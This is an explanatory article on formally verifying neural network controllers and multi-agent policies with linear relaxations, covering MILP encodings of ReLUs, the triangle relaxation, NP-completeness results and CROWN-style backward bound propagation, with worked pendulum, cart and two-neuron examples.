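# Verifying neural network controllers and multi-agent policies with linear relaxation

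## What is to be proved, and what a relaxation can prove

A neural controller is a neural network that steers a physical system. It takes in measurements, such as an angle and a speed, and outputs an action, such as a force. Training produces a long formula full of fitted numbers that nobody can check by reading. Neural network verification is the attempt to prove things about such formulas for every input in a given range, including inputs nobody tried. The exact problem is hard, and linear relaxation is one of the main ways around it. It replaces the exact description of the network and its surroundings with a looser one made of straight lines and flat planes, which a computer can handle quickly and which still covers everything the real system can do.

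### The closed loop and its bad states

Time runs in steps. Write x(t) for the state of the system at step t, a list of numbers that fixes where the system is and how it is moving. The controller π maps the state to an action, and the dynamics f turn the state and the action into the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial built on this equation. Engineers call this a closed loop because the action changes the state and the changed state goes back into the network. When the network belongs to an agent, especially one of several, the usual word for π is "policy", but it is still a function from the agent's observations to its actions.

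A pendulum makes a convenient example. Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, studied a network trained to hold one upright. The state is an angle θ, with zero for upright, and an angular velocity v. At each step the network picks a torque a between −2 and 2, and then

new v = v + (15 sin θ + 3a)/20
new θ = θ + (new v)/20

The term 15 sin θ is gravity pulling the pendulum further over, and 3a is the controller's push.

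A safety question adds two sets to the loop: the starting states X₀, where a run may begin, and the bad states B, which no run may enter. The system is safe if x(t) stays outside B for every start in X₀ and every step t, or every step up to some horizon N if the question has a time limit. To state this in terms of sets, let R(0) be X₀, and let R(t+1) be the set of states that the loop can reach in one step from R(t). The system is safe if none of these reachable sets overlaps B. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) adds a goal set, where every run must end, and so requires the last reachable set to lie inside it. With sensor noise or unpredictable surroundings, the dynamics allow several next states, and the definition still covers every possible run.

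Simulation can refute safety but cannot prove it. Suppose we draw ten thousand starts at random from X₀ and run the loop from each. If any run enters B, the system is unsafe. If none does, it may still be unsafe, because the possible inputs are effectively infinite in number, as Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, and we cannot try them all. If the starts that lead to B fill one millionth of X₀, ten thousand uniform random draws will miss all of them about 99 times in 100. Search methods that look for failures can aim better than random draws, but finding no failures still guarantees nothing, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) stress in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. Statistical methods can usefully estimate how often a policy fails, but such an estimate does not prove that it never fails.

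The pendulum shows what a proof adds to random sampling, which can find a counterexample but can't show that none exists. Akintunde and colleagues asked whether a pendulum leaning left and moving left, with velocity between −0.18 and −0.10, could be moving left at 0.20 or faster one step later. Their solver found such a case, in which the network applied a tiny torque in the wrong direction, −0.018. (The starting angle they print, −0.049, lies outside the query's printed range of −π/8 to −π/16, so one of the two is probably a misprint. The equations above do give a velocity of about −0.204 for the printed start and torque.) They then asked the mirror-image question on the right, and the solver reported that no such case exists.

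### Linear programs, integer programs and relaxations

Both answers came from solving an optimisation problem. A linear program (LP) is the problem of finding real numbers that maximise or minimise a linear function while satisfying a list of linear equations and inequalities, and efficient algorithms for it have existed for decades. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is the same except that some of the variables must be whole numbers, in practice mostly 0 or 1. A 0–1 variable can represent a choice between two cases, such as whether a ReLU, the function max(0, y) that many of these networks apply at each neuron, passes its input on or outputs zero. Akintunde and colleagues used one such variable per ReLU, and one copy of the network and the dynamics per time step, to write constraints that have a solution exactly when some run from X₀ is in a given target set after n steps.

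Exact verification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in the worst case. One step of the pendulum needed 246 0–1 variables and took about 50 milliseconds to solve. The size of the program grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the solving time grows much faster. In a second series of queries, it rose from 0.06 seconds for one step to between 77 and 150 seconds for eight.

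A relaxation drops the expensive part. For a MILP, this means letting each 0–1 variable take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary LP. Curved functions get a similar treatment. Li and colleagues define a linear relaxation of a function h over a box of inputs as a pair of linear functions that enclose it:

A_ℓ x + b_ℓ ≤ h(x) ≤ A_u x + b_u for every x in the box

Either way, every solution of the original constraints still satisfies the new ones. The new ones also admit solutions that correspond to nothing real.

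### What follows from the enlarged system

Akintunde and colleagues have a second example that is small enough to work by hand, a 1 kg cart on a frictionless track. A force a, applied for one second, moves the cart from position p with velocity u to position p + u + a/2. Suppose the cart starts at position 4 with velocity 1. To introduce a whole-number choice, suppose also that the controller can only push at full strength, either forwards (a = 1) or backwards (a = −1). This restriction is realistic, since the pole-balancing controller analysed in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017) could only choose between +10 and −10 newtons. We can write the choice as a 0–1 variable δ, with a = 2δ − 1. The next position is then 4.5 + δ, which is either 4.5 or 5.5. If δ can instead take any value from 0 to 1, the cart can end up anywhere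 between those two positions.

Suppose first that the bad states are the positions from 6 onwards. The relaxed cart gets no further than 5.5. The relaxed cart can do everything the real cart can, so the real cart is safe. The same argument works for any system. If S is the set of real runs and Ŝ is the set of runs that the relaxed constraints allow, then S ⊆ Ŝ, so whatever holds for every run in Ŝ holds for every run in S, no matter how much bigger Ŝ is.

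Suppose instead that a gate comes down between positions 4.9 and 5.1 at the end of the second. The relaxed cart can be under it, because δ = 1/2 gives no push, but the real cart cannot, because it always pushes one way or the other. A verifier that works only with the relaxed problem finds a crash that no real run contains, and it cannot distinguish this crash from a real one. So a bad run in the relaxed system does not prove that the real system has one.

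The relaxation gap is the difference between the relaxation's bound and the true optimum. It depends on the quantity being bounded, even when the cart and the relaxation stay the same. The furthest right the cart can get is 5.5 in both the exact and relaxed problems, so the gap is zero. The closest it can come to position 5 is 0.5, but the relaxed bound is 0, so the gap is 0.5.

This argument requires S ⊆ Ŝ, which many reasonable-looking simplifications don't guarantee. For the pendulum, Akintunde and colleagues replaced the sine and cosine in the dynamics with networks trained to imitate them. Their definition allows the error of such a network to be measured, for example, as an average over a sample, so the network can be very close on average and still miss some true behaviour. Finding Ŝ safe therefore strictly shows only that the approximated system is safe. They acknowledge that the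 effect of the approximation grows with the number of steps. Two straight lines that enclose the sine may approximate it much less closely, but a safety proof that uses them also holds for the real pendulum equations.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never returns "safe" for an unsafe system. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, a complete verifier never returns "unknown" and returns "violated" only when the property fails. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, so the usefulness of a sound verifier depends on how often it returns "safe" for systems that are safe.

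Solving a single relaxation once gives a sound but incomplete verifier. It is partly a matter of convention what the verifier should report when the enlarged system reaches the bad states. Some of the methods in Liu and colleagues' survey may then return "violated" even though the property holds, which could easily mislead a user. α,β-CROWN returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", and it returns "falsified" only when it has found an actual counterexample.

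According to Li and colleagues, the tool usually runs its methods in order of increasing computation. It first uses gradients to search for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes one set of relaxed bounds over the whole input region. If those are too loose, it splits the region into pieces and bounds each one separately, which gives tighter bounds because a curve is closer to a straight line over a shorter interval. Li and colleagues call this last stage complete, but in practice it has a time limit, and the tool returns "unknown" if it runs out of time. The exact MILP encoding is sound and complete for a fixed number of steps, ignoring rounding errors, but it requires the computation described above.

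### Claims that some run succeeds

Now suppose a loading chute replaces the gate, opening over the same stretch of track, and we want to show that the cart can be under it in time. The relaxed problem again has the solution δ = 1/2, but the real cart still cannot get there in time. The extra run that caused a false alarm earlier now causes a false success, which is worse because the verifier has certified something untrue. A successful run in Ŝ does not imply one in S. The relaxation can prove only that S has no successful run, which follows when even the enlarged system Ŝ has none.

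Relaxation works well for Everett's goal condition, which requires every run to end in the goal set, because a proof for Ŝ also covers S. The same reasoning fails for the claim that some run ends in the goal set.

This is simple to fix for a single run. One can take the starting state from the relaxed solution, simulate the real system from it (choosing any disturbances as well), and check whether the run succeeds. If it does, that run is the proof, and the relaxation was used only to find it.

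Strategies are harder to verify. A team of agents has a winning strategy if there is some way for it to act that achieves its outcome against every behavior of the opponents and the environment. Relaxing the team's choices makes winning easier, and the team may win with a fractional action, such as half a push, that it can't actually take. Relaxing everyone else's choices makes winning harder, and the team may lose to moves that nobody can make. Dropping all the whole-number constraints at once has both effects, so neither a win nor a loss in the relaxed game implies the same result in the real one.

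A sound method can enlarge the opponents' options, but it must leave the team's options unchanged or reduce them. It is often easiest to fix the team's policies first, for example as trained networks. The claim that these policies win against every response is then again a claim about all runs. Relaxing the networks is sound here because it only adds runs on which the team might fail. The relaxed game alone still cannot show that good policies exist.

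### Two meanings of "parameterised"

The word "parameterised" has two largely unrelated meanings here. Manganaris and colleagues describe learned robot policies as "parameterized by deep NNs", where the parameters are the network's weights, which determine the policy and stay fixed during verification. In the older literature on multi-agent systems, such as *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), the parameter is the number of agents. A system in this sense consists of copies of an agent template, and the property has to hold for any number of copies.

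A proof about one network in one loop covers infinitely many states of a single system, whereas a proof about a parameterised system covers infinitely many systems. The linear programs described so far cannot provide the second kind of proof on their own, because each has variables for a fixed number of agents.

### Where the methods came from

Several groups developed encodings of ReLU networks at about the same time, around 2017. Lomuscio and Maganti published a mixed-integer encoding in June 2017. Others combined linear programming with logical constraint solvers. Akintunde and colleagues later wrote that these tools, including their own, appeared to have been developed independently. All of that work concerned a network on its own. The 2018 pendulum paper put the network in a loop with its environment and reported no known earlier method that gave guarantees for such systems.

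Multi-agent systems followed in 2020. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) describes that year's work by Akintunde and co-authors, in which each agent had a neural network for perception and ordinary control logic for choosing actions. A MILP solver checked properties written in a logic that can express what coalitions of agents can bring about. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) extended this work to several agents with memory and to properties without a time limit. They pair a fast, over-approximating bounding method with an exact MILP method because the fast one cannot settle every case.

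The terminology of the early papers can mislead. Lomuscio and Maganti's main theorem states that a network can produce a given output if and only if "the linear program" has a solution. Their program contains 0–1 variables, so it would now be called a MILP, and the theorem is about an exact encoding. If those variables are allowed to take fractional values, the program still has a solution whenever the network can produce the output, but a solution no longer guarantees that the network can produce it.

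## How a ReLU network becomes a linear program

A ReLU network alternates between two operations. The first takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and adds constants, so a neuron with inputs x₁ and x₂ might compute y = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1. The second applies max(0, y) to each result. The weighted sums are already linear equations, so a linear program can include them directly. The max is not linear and has to be encoded with linear constraints. It is enough to work out the encoding for a single ReLU, because the program for a whole network repeats constraints of the same form for every neuron.

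### One ReLU, one 0–1 variable

Let y be the input of a ReLU and z its output, and suppose that y always lies between two known numbers l and u. If l ≥ 0, then z = y over the whole range, and if u ≤ 0, then z = 0. Both are linear equations, so these stable neurons cost nothing. The difficulty comes from unstable neurons, where l < 0 < u and the ReLU can be in either case. For these, add a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

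z ≥ 0
z ≥ y
z ≤ uδ
z ≤ y − l(1 − δ)

When δ = 1, the last inequality becomes z ≤ y. Combined with z ≥ y, this gives z = y, and z ≥ 0 then restricts this case to nonnegative inputs. When δ = 0, the third inequality becomes z ≤ 0. Combined with z ≥ 0, this gives z = 0, and z ≥ y then restricts this case to nonpositive inputs. The solutions are therefore exactly the points on the graph of the ReLU. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) uses this version and credits it to Tjeng and Tedrake. It is usually called the big-M encoding, because textbooks write M for a constant large enough to switch a constraint off. Here those constants are u and −l.

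The simplest way to find l and u is interval arithmetic, which propagates ranges through the network one layer at a time. If x₁ lies in [0, 1] and x₂ in [−1, 1], then 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 lies in [−2, 6], and the ReLU's output lies in [0, 6], which the next layer takes as an input range. This method needs a bounded set of inputs. Without one, suitable l and u may not exist, as Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. A verifier for a controller normally starts from a box of states, so this condition is easy to meet.

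### From the 0–1 variable to a triangle

Now let δ take any value between 0 and 1. It still appears in two of the inequalities, but a little algebra removes it and shows which pairs (y, z) remain. Multiply z ≤ uδ by −l, which is positive, and multiply z ≤ y − l(1 − δ) by u. Adding the results gives

(u − l)z ≤ −ulδ + uy − ul + ulδ = u(y − l)

The terms with δ cancel, and dividing by u − l leaves

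z ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

This is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Eliminating δ loses nothing, because if a pair (y, z) satisfies this inequality along with z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y, then δ = z/u satisfies all four relaxed constraints.

So the relaxed ReLU allows exactly the points in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). All three corners lie on the true graph, so no smaller convex region can contain that graph. Bunel and colleagues trace this triangle relaxation to Planet, a verifier that Ehlers published in 2017. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used a looser relaxation, which in Bunel and colleagues' reconstruction replaces the triangle's sloping upper edge with a flat upper bound, z ≤ u.

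The triangle is furthest from the truth at the kink. The distance between its upper edge and the ReLU is zero at y = l, grows until y = 0 and shrinks to zero again at y = u. Putting y = 0 into the formula for the edge gives the largest gap:

−ul/(u − l)

The gap is 0.5 for the interval [−1, 1] and 0.9 for [−1, 9]. It is always less than the smaller of u and −l, and at least half of it. A neuron whose input barely crosses zero therefore adds little error, however far the interval extends on the other side. Doubling both ends of the interval doubles the gap, which is one reason relaxations get worse over larger sets of inputs.

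The exact program gives the same answers for any large enough constants, but the relaxation depends heavily on them. Lomuscio and Maganti's encoding used a single "sufficiently large" constant M for every neuron, in place of u and −l. The same elimination then gives z ≤ (y + M)/2, so with M = 1000 the relaxed neuron can output 500 when its input is 0. For an input range of [−1, 1], the tight constants allow only 0.5. Choosing M too small is worse, because the constraints then exclude some of the network's real behavior and the verifier is no longer sound.

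### The exact problem is NP-complete

When the δs must be whole numbers, a solver may in the worst case have to try all 2ⁿ combinations for n unstable neurons. Almost certainly, no better encoding avoids this in general.

The formal problem is to decide whether a ReLU network maps some input in one region to an output in another, where linear inequalities define both regions. If the outputs in the second region are unsafe, such an input is a counterexample to safety. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if a computer can also translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time.

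Katz and colleagues claimed NP-completeness in 2017, and later papers usually cite them for it. The claim is right, but their proofs of membership in NP and NP-hardness both had errors. Sälzer and Lange found and repaired these errors in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

One half of the proof has to show that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues guess an input as the certificate, run the network on it and check the output. But the input is a list of real numbers, which can take arbitrarily many digits to write down, and the original proof gives no reason why a short input should exist. Sälzer and Lange instead use a 0 or 1 for each ReLU to fix which case it is in, which is in effect the list of δs. Once all the cases are fixed, each ReLU becomes a linear equation with a linear inequality, so the problem becomes an LP, which can be solved in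 polynomial time. In the 2022 version, Sälzer and Lange also recover the step missing from the original proof. If such an LP has a solution, it has one that is short to write down, so a short input exists.

The other half of the proof must show that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. It usually starts from 3SAT, where the task is to set true-or-false variables so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations. A network can evaluate a clause with a single ReLU. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise.

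The trouble is that network inputs are real numbers, and no set of linear inequalities allows 0 and 1 while excluding 1/2. Katz and colleagues therefore added a small subnetwork to check each input x:

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1)

They meant its output to lie between 0 and ε only when x is within ε of 0 or 1. But for small ε, the output at x = 1/2 is 0, so 1/2 passes the check. In fact every input from 0 to 1 passes. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

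ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2

which equals |x − 1/2| − 1/2 and is zero only at 0 and 1. (Katz and colleagues repaired this half themselves, in a slightly different way, in an extended version of their paper. The gap in the other half remained.) The repaired check also shows where the hardness comes from. Two ReLUs and one condition on their output are enough to force a real number to be whole, so an exact verifier for ReLU networks can also solve integer problems.

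Limiting the total number of ReLUs makes the problem easier. With at most k ReLUs, there are at most 2ᵏ LPs to solve, so if k is fixed, the time is polynomial in everything else. Restricting the shape of the network does not help much. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output, and Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that it stays NP-complete when no hidden layer has more than four neurons.

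Those results are about finding a counterexample. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) treats the safety claim itself, that no input pushes the output above a threshold, and proves that it is coNP-hard to decide, even with one hidden layer and one output. (In a coNP problem, every "no" answer has a certificate that is easy to check.) So unless P = NP, any sound verifier that always finishes in polynomial time, including one based on a relaxation, must leave some safe networks unproved. If it proved them all, it would decide a coNP-hard problem in polynomial time.

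A typical search is shorter than the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. They still proved several properties, because the search could skip many of the ReLUs.

### A controller with two neurons

Katz and colleagues explain their method on a tiny network with one input, two ReLUs and an output that always equals the input. Reversing its sign gives a controller:

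π(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If x is positive, the first ReLU outputs x and the second outputs 0. If x is negative, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x. Either way, π(x) = −x. Let the next state be x⁺ = x + π(x), and let x start anywhere in [−1, 1]. The controller cancels the state, so x⁺ is always 0.

Interval arithmetic gives a loose bound here. Each ReLU's output lies in [0, 1], so π(x) lies in [−1, 1], and adding x from [−1, 1] gives [−2, 2] for the next state. This interval is twice as wide as the starting one, although the true set of next states is a single point.

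The controller's range is exact, since π(x) takes every value from −1 to 1. A perfect analysis of the network's output range, done separately from the plant, would therefore not have helped. The whole error comes from the final addition, where interval arithmetic allows the state x = 1 to occur with the action 1, although the controller outputs −1 there. Everett mentions methods for feedback loops that have this weakness because they assume the controller could output its extreme values at every state.

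An LP can include the controller and the plant together, with the same variable x in both. Write z₁ for the output of ReLU(x) and z₂ for the output of ReLU(−x). Both inputs range over [−1, 1], so l = −1 and u = 1 for each, and the triangles give

z₁ ≥ 0, z₁ ≥ x, z₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2
z₂ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ −x, z₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2

The next state is x − z₁ + z₂. To find the largest value it can take, average the constraints z₁ ≥ 0 and z₁ ≥ x, which gives z₁ ≥ x/2. Then

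x − z₁ + z₂ ≤ x − x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2

The relaxed system attains this bound at x = 0, with z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1/2. By symmetry the smallest value is −1/2, so the LP bounds the next state within [−1/2, 1/2]. This interval is a quarter as wide as the one from interval arithmetic, but still wider than the exact result, which is the single point 0.

The error comes from letting the 0–1 variables take fractional values. At the point where the bound is attained, the second neuron has input 0 and output z₂ = 1/2. Its constraints there are z₂ ≤ δ₂ and z₂ ≤ 1 − δ₂, which force δ₂ = 1/2, so the ReLU is half on and half off. If δ₂ were 0 or 1, the output would be 0. The relaxed cart could apply half a push for the same reason.

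If the bad states begin at 0.6, this LP proves that the system avoids them in one step, but interval arithmetic doesn't. If they begin at 0.4, neither method proves that it does.

### Backward bound propagation

The proof of the 1/2 bound above replaced each ReLU with a straight line and collected terms, without using an LP solver. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) turned this into a general procedure named CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. auto_LiRPA, the software library that computes bounds for α,β-CROWN, extends the procedure from plain networks to any function built from supported elementary operations. The same calculation can therefore include both the network and the dynamics of the plant.

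For each unstable ReLU, the procedure needs one line above the graph and one below it:

αy ≤ z ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

The upper line is the sloping edge of the triangle. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. This lower line never exceeds the ReLU, because αy is at most y when y is positive and at most 0 when y is negative.

To find an upper bound on the next state, begin at the output and work backwards:

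x⁺ = x − z₁ + z₂

The coefficient of z₂ is positive, so a larger z₂ makes the expression larger, and an upper bound needs the upper line, z₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. The coefficient of z₁ is negative, so a smaller z₁ makes the expression larger, and an upper bound needs the lower line, z₁ ≥ αx. Substituting both gives

x⁺ ≤ x − αx + (1 − x)/2 = (1/2 − α)x + 1/2

Only x is left, and the largest value of a linear function over an interval is at one of its ends. Over [−1, 1] the bound is

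|1/2 − α| + 1/2

With α = 1/2, this is 0.5, the same as the LP's bound. With α = 0 or α = 1, it is 1. All three bounds are valid, but a bound of 1 is twice as far from the true value as a bound of 0.5. A lower bound works the same way with the two kinds of line swapped.

In a deeper network, one round of substitutions gives an expression that is linear in the inputs y of the last layer's ReLUs. Each y is a weighted sum of the previous layer's ReLU outputs, so replacing y with that sum introduces no error. The procedure then replaces each of those outputs with the line that matches the sign of its new coefficient, and repeats both steps until only the network's inputs remain. Over a box of inputs, the final expression is largest when each input with a positive coefficient is at its upper end and each input with a negative coefficient is at its lower end.

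The order of the calculation makes the bounds tight. The algorithm that Li and colleagues describe adds up the contributions to a variable from every operation that uses it before moving further back. In the example, the direct route from x to the output contributes a coefficient of 1, the route through z₁ contributes −α, and the route through z₂ contributes −1/2. These add up to 1/2 − α, so most or all of the dependence on x cancels. Interval arithmetic replaces x with a range at the start, so the terms cannot cancel.

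### Choosing the slopes

The best value of α depends on the expression being bounded. For the first neuron alone, with x in [−1, 1], an upper bound on −ReLU(x) is the maximum of −αx, which is α, so α = 0 is best and gives the true maximum of 0. For x − ReLU(x), the bound is the maximum of (1 − α)x, which is 1 − α, so α = 1 is best and also gives the true maximum of 0. A slope of 1/2, which was ideal for the full controller, would give 0.5 in both cases.

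Fast-Lin, the method that CROWN built on, sets the lower slope equal to the upper one, u/(u − l). In the two-neuron example this happens to be the best choice. Zhang and colleagues let the two slopes differ from neuron to neuron, which improved the certified bounds by up to 26% in their experiments. α-CROWN optimises the slopes by following the gradient, as in training a network, which is possible because the final bound is a differentiable function of the slopes almost everywhere. In the example, reducing α from 1 in small steps lowers the bound until α reaches 1/2.

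Choosing the slopes amounts to choosing a solution of the LP's dual. The unknowns in the dual are non-negative weights on the LP's constraints. Adding up the weighted constraints gives a bound on the objective, and the dual problem is to find the weights that give the best bound. For the first neuron in the example, giving weight 1 − α to z₁ ≥ 0 and weight α to z₁ ≥ x produces z₁ ≥ αx, which is the lower line with slope α. The slope is therefore the weight on z₁ ≥ x, one of the triangle's two lower edges.

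By LP duality, any non-negative weights that satisfy the dual constraints give a valid bound, so every α between 0 and 1 proves a bound, even if the optimisation stopped early. The best weights give exactly the LP's optimum, which is why α = 1/2 recovered 0.5.

The same holds in deeper networks. In the relaxed problem, a ReLU output with a negative coefficient lies on the lower boundary of its triangle, at max(0, y), and −max(0, y) is the smallest value of −αy over all α in [0, 1]. The LP's optimum is therefore a maximum over states of a minimum over slopes, while backward propagation with the best slopes computes a minimum over slopes of a maximum over states. The expression is linear in the state and in each layer's slopes, so the two are equal by the minimax theorem, applied layer by layer. The argument holds the intervals [l, u] fixed and assumes they are no tighter than the relaxed constraints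 on earlier layers imply. If tighter intervals come from another source, the LP can give a tighter bound than backward propagation with the best slopes.

Optimising slopes therefore cannot remove the triangle's own error. In the two-neuron example, no slope gets below 0.5.

### Why bounds on earlier layers matter

Every triangle depends on its bounds l and u, which in a deep network come from earlier relaxations. Suppose the next state from the example, x − z₁ + z₂, becomes the input y₃ of a third ReLU with output z₃. The true values are y₃ = 0 and z₃ = 0.

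Interval arithmetic gives y₃ the range [−2, 2], so the upper edge of its triangle is z₃ ≤ (y₃ + 2)/2. The LP as a whole implies y₃ ≤ 0.5, but the edge was built from the wider range, so the LP's bound on z₃ is 1.25. If the verifier first computes the range [−0.5, 0.5] for y₃ and builds the triangle from that, the edge becomes z₃ ≤ (y₃ + 0.5)/2, and the bound on z₃ falls to 0.5 with the same network and solver.

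Better bounds can also remove a relaxation. If we add 0.6 to the third neuron's input, interval arithmetic gives [−1.4, 2.6], which covers both cases of the ReLU. The tighter calculation gives [0.1, 1.1], so the neuron is stable and the equation z₃ = y₃ replaces the triangle.

The careful way to get these ranges with an LP solver is to go through the network layer by layer and solve two LPs for each neuron, one for its smallest input and one for its largest. Bunel and colleagues warn that recomputing every range can take a lot of computation, and they found that updating only some of the layers is enough for some problems. Li and colleagues get the ranges from backward propagation, treating each neuron in turn as if it were the network's output. They call this the simplest and tightest of the available approaches, but it requires a separate pass all the way back to the input for every neuron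 whose range the verifier needs.

A verifier can also adjust the slopes in those earlier passes to improve the final bound. Doing so changes the intervals, so the bound can be tighter than one from an LP built with the original intervals.

### Why graphics processors favour propagation

Even if the best slopes only match the LP, using them is faster than giving the LP to a solver. Bunel and colleagues identify the time spent on LPs as a bottleneck that can grow considerably with the size of the network.

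The simplex method, a standard way to solve LPs, performs a series of pivots. Each pivot swaps one variable for another in a table of equations, starting from the table the previous pivot produced. The number of pivots is not known in advance. This makes the work hard to divide among the thousands of small processing units in a graphics processor, which work best when they all carry out the same operation on different numbers.

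Backward propagation suits this hardware much better. It consists mostly of matrix multiplications, along with simple formulas for the lines, and the sequence of operations is the same for every box of inputs. Li and colleagues say it takes about as long as the backward pass that computes gradients in training, which graphics processors already run very efficiently. The same sequence can also run on many boxes at once, which matters when a verifier splits a problem into cases. α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at a time.

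CROWN is fast even without a graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues reported that it certified a bound for a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core, while Reluplex can take several hours on a network with 300. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Reluplex, because it was computing the exact answer and CROWN only a bound on it.

Slope optimisation also has the practical advantage that it can be stopped early, because it gives a valid bound after every step. An LP solver that moves through feasible points of the relaxed problem gives no such bound if it stops before reaching the optimum, only a value that the relaxed system can attain. With slope optimisation, a verifier can therefore take a few gradient steps on an easy region, stop as soon as the bound clears the threshold, and leave more time for harder regions.

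## When the relaxation is exact, and how far off it can be

For the two-neuron controller, the LP could only bound the next state between −1/2 and 1/2, although the next state is always 0. The same triangle relaxation is exact on some problems, and on others its error can be arbitrarily large. The error depends on the network's weights, the input region and the quantity being bounded.

### Conditions for an exact bound

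The simplest case is a region where every neuron is stable. The LP then contains no triangles, so its minimum and maximum are both exact.

Even with unstable neurons, the LP can return a solution in which every relaxed 0–1 variable is 0 or 1. That solution is a real run of the network. No real run can beat the LP's optimum, so the bound is exact, though only for that query.

Requiring the 0–1 variables to be integers is a slightly too strict test of exactness. A ReLU with y = z = 0.5 and input range [−1, 1] lies on its true graph, but its constraints allow any δ from 0.5 to 1, so a solver might return 0.7. Checking whether z = max(0, y) for every neuron is safer. An even simpler test is to run the network on the input from the LP's solution. If the output equals the bound, the bound is exact.

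An LP can also be exact because of the direction in which it optimises. Suppose it minimises z₁ + 2z₂. Both coefficients are positive, so the optimiser makes each z as small as its triangle allows, which is max(0, y), the true output. The triangle's error lies entirely above the ReLU, so it doesn't affect this minimum. With one hidden layer, the minimum is therefore exact whenever the output weights of all unstable neurons are non-negative.

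In deeper networks, the weights between hidden layers matter too. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira, 2026) studies networks whose weights after the first layer are all non-negative, except on connections that skip from the input straight to a later layer, which may have any sign. The output of such a network is a convex function of its input. The paper proves that, for each fixed input, the smallest output the relaxation allows is the network's true output.

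The proof is by induction over layers. Every point of a triangle lies on or above the ReLU, so the first layer's relaxed outputs are at least as large as the true ones. Non-negative weights preserve this ordering, so the next layer's inputs and outputs are also at least as large as the true ones. The network's relaxed output is therefore never below its true output, and since the true run also satisfies the relaxation, the minimum relaxed output equals the true output. This holds for every input, so minimising over a box of inputs is also exact. The argument uses only the triangles' lower edges, so it holds however loose the intervals are.

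One negative weight between hidden layers can break the induction, because an output that is too high then makes the next layer's input too low. Even without negative weights there, maximising over the relaxation is generally not exact, because the optimum tends to lie on the upper edges. But the network is then convex, so its maximum over a box is at a corner and can be found by running the network on every corner. The pendulum's two state variables give four corners, while twenty variables would give over a million. Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira build an upper relaxation from these corner values. Together with the lower one, it gives the convex hull of the network's graph, the smallest convex region containing it.

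In the two-neuron controller's next state, x − z₁ + z₂, the coefficients of z₁ and z₂ have opposite signs, so maximising it pushes z₁ down to its true value but z₂ up to the top of its triangle. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) uses the same observation to remove 0–1 variables from the exact MILP. A neuron in the last hidden layer needs no 0–1 variable if its weight makes the optimiser push its output down. Each unstable neuron in that layer therefore needs one for either the minimum or the maximum, but not both, which halves the layer's total over the two problems.

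Xu and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, no further saving is possible in earlier layers. This must be a claim about networks in general, because the input-convex networks above need no 0–1 variables in any layer when minimising. Their verifier avoids this restriction by treating each hidden layer as the last one when computing that layer's ranges. They report that the encoding alone reduced verification time by up to 34.4% compared with a standard MILP.

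### The maximum of two numbers

A network needs only one ReLU to compute the larger of two numbers:

max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x)

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, work through this function on the unit square, where x and y both lie in [0, 1]. The true minimum is 0 and the true maximum is 1. The ReLU's input y − x lies in [−1, 1], so the triangle for its output z is

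z ≥ 0, z ≥ y − x, z ≤ (y − x + 1)/2

The minimum is exact, because x + z ≥ x ≥ 0 and the network does output 0 when x = y = 0. For the maximum, the upper edge gives

x + z ≤ x + (y − x + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2

which is 1.5 at x = y = 1. At that point the ReLU's input is 0, but the relaxation lets it output 1/2.

The error arises because the triangle depends only on y − x, which is 0 at both the corner (1, 1) and the centre of the square, (1/2, 1/2). The centre is the midpoint of (1, 0), where z = 0, and (0, 1), where z = 1, so every convex relaxation has to allow z = 1/2 there. This causes no error at the centre, because x + z is then only 1. But the triangle must also allow z = 1/2 at (1, 1), where x + z is then 3/2. Another convex relaxation could require z = 0 at that corner, because it isn't between any other points of the square.

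A relaxation that relates z to x and y separately avoids this. On the unit square, the true output satisfies z ≤ 1 − x, since y is at most 1. Adding this one inequality gives the exact bound x + z ≤ 1.

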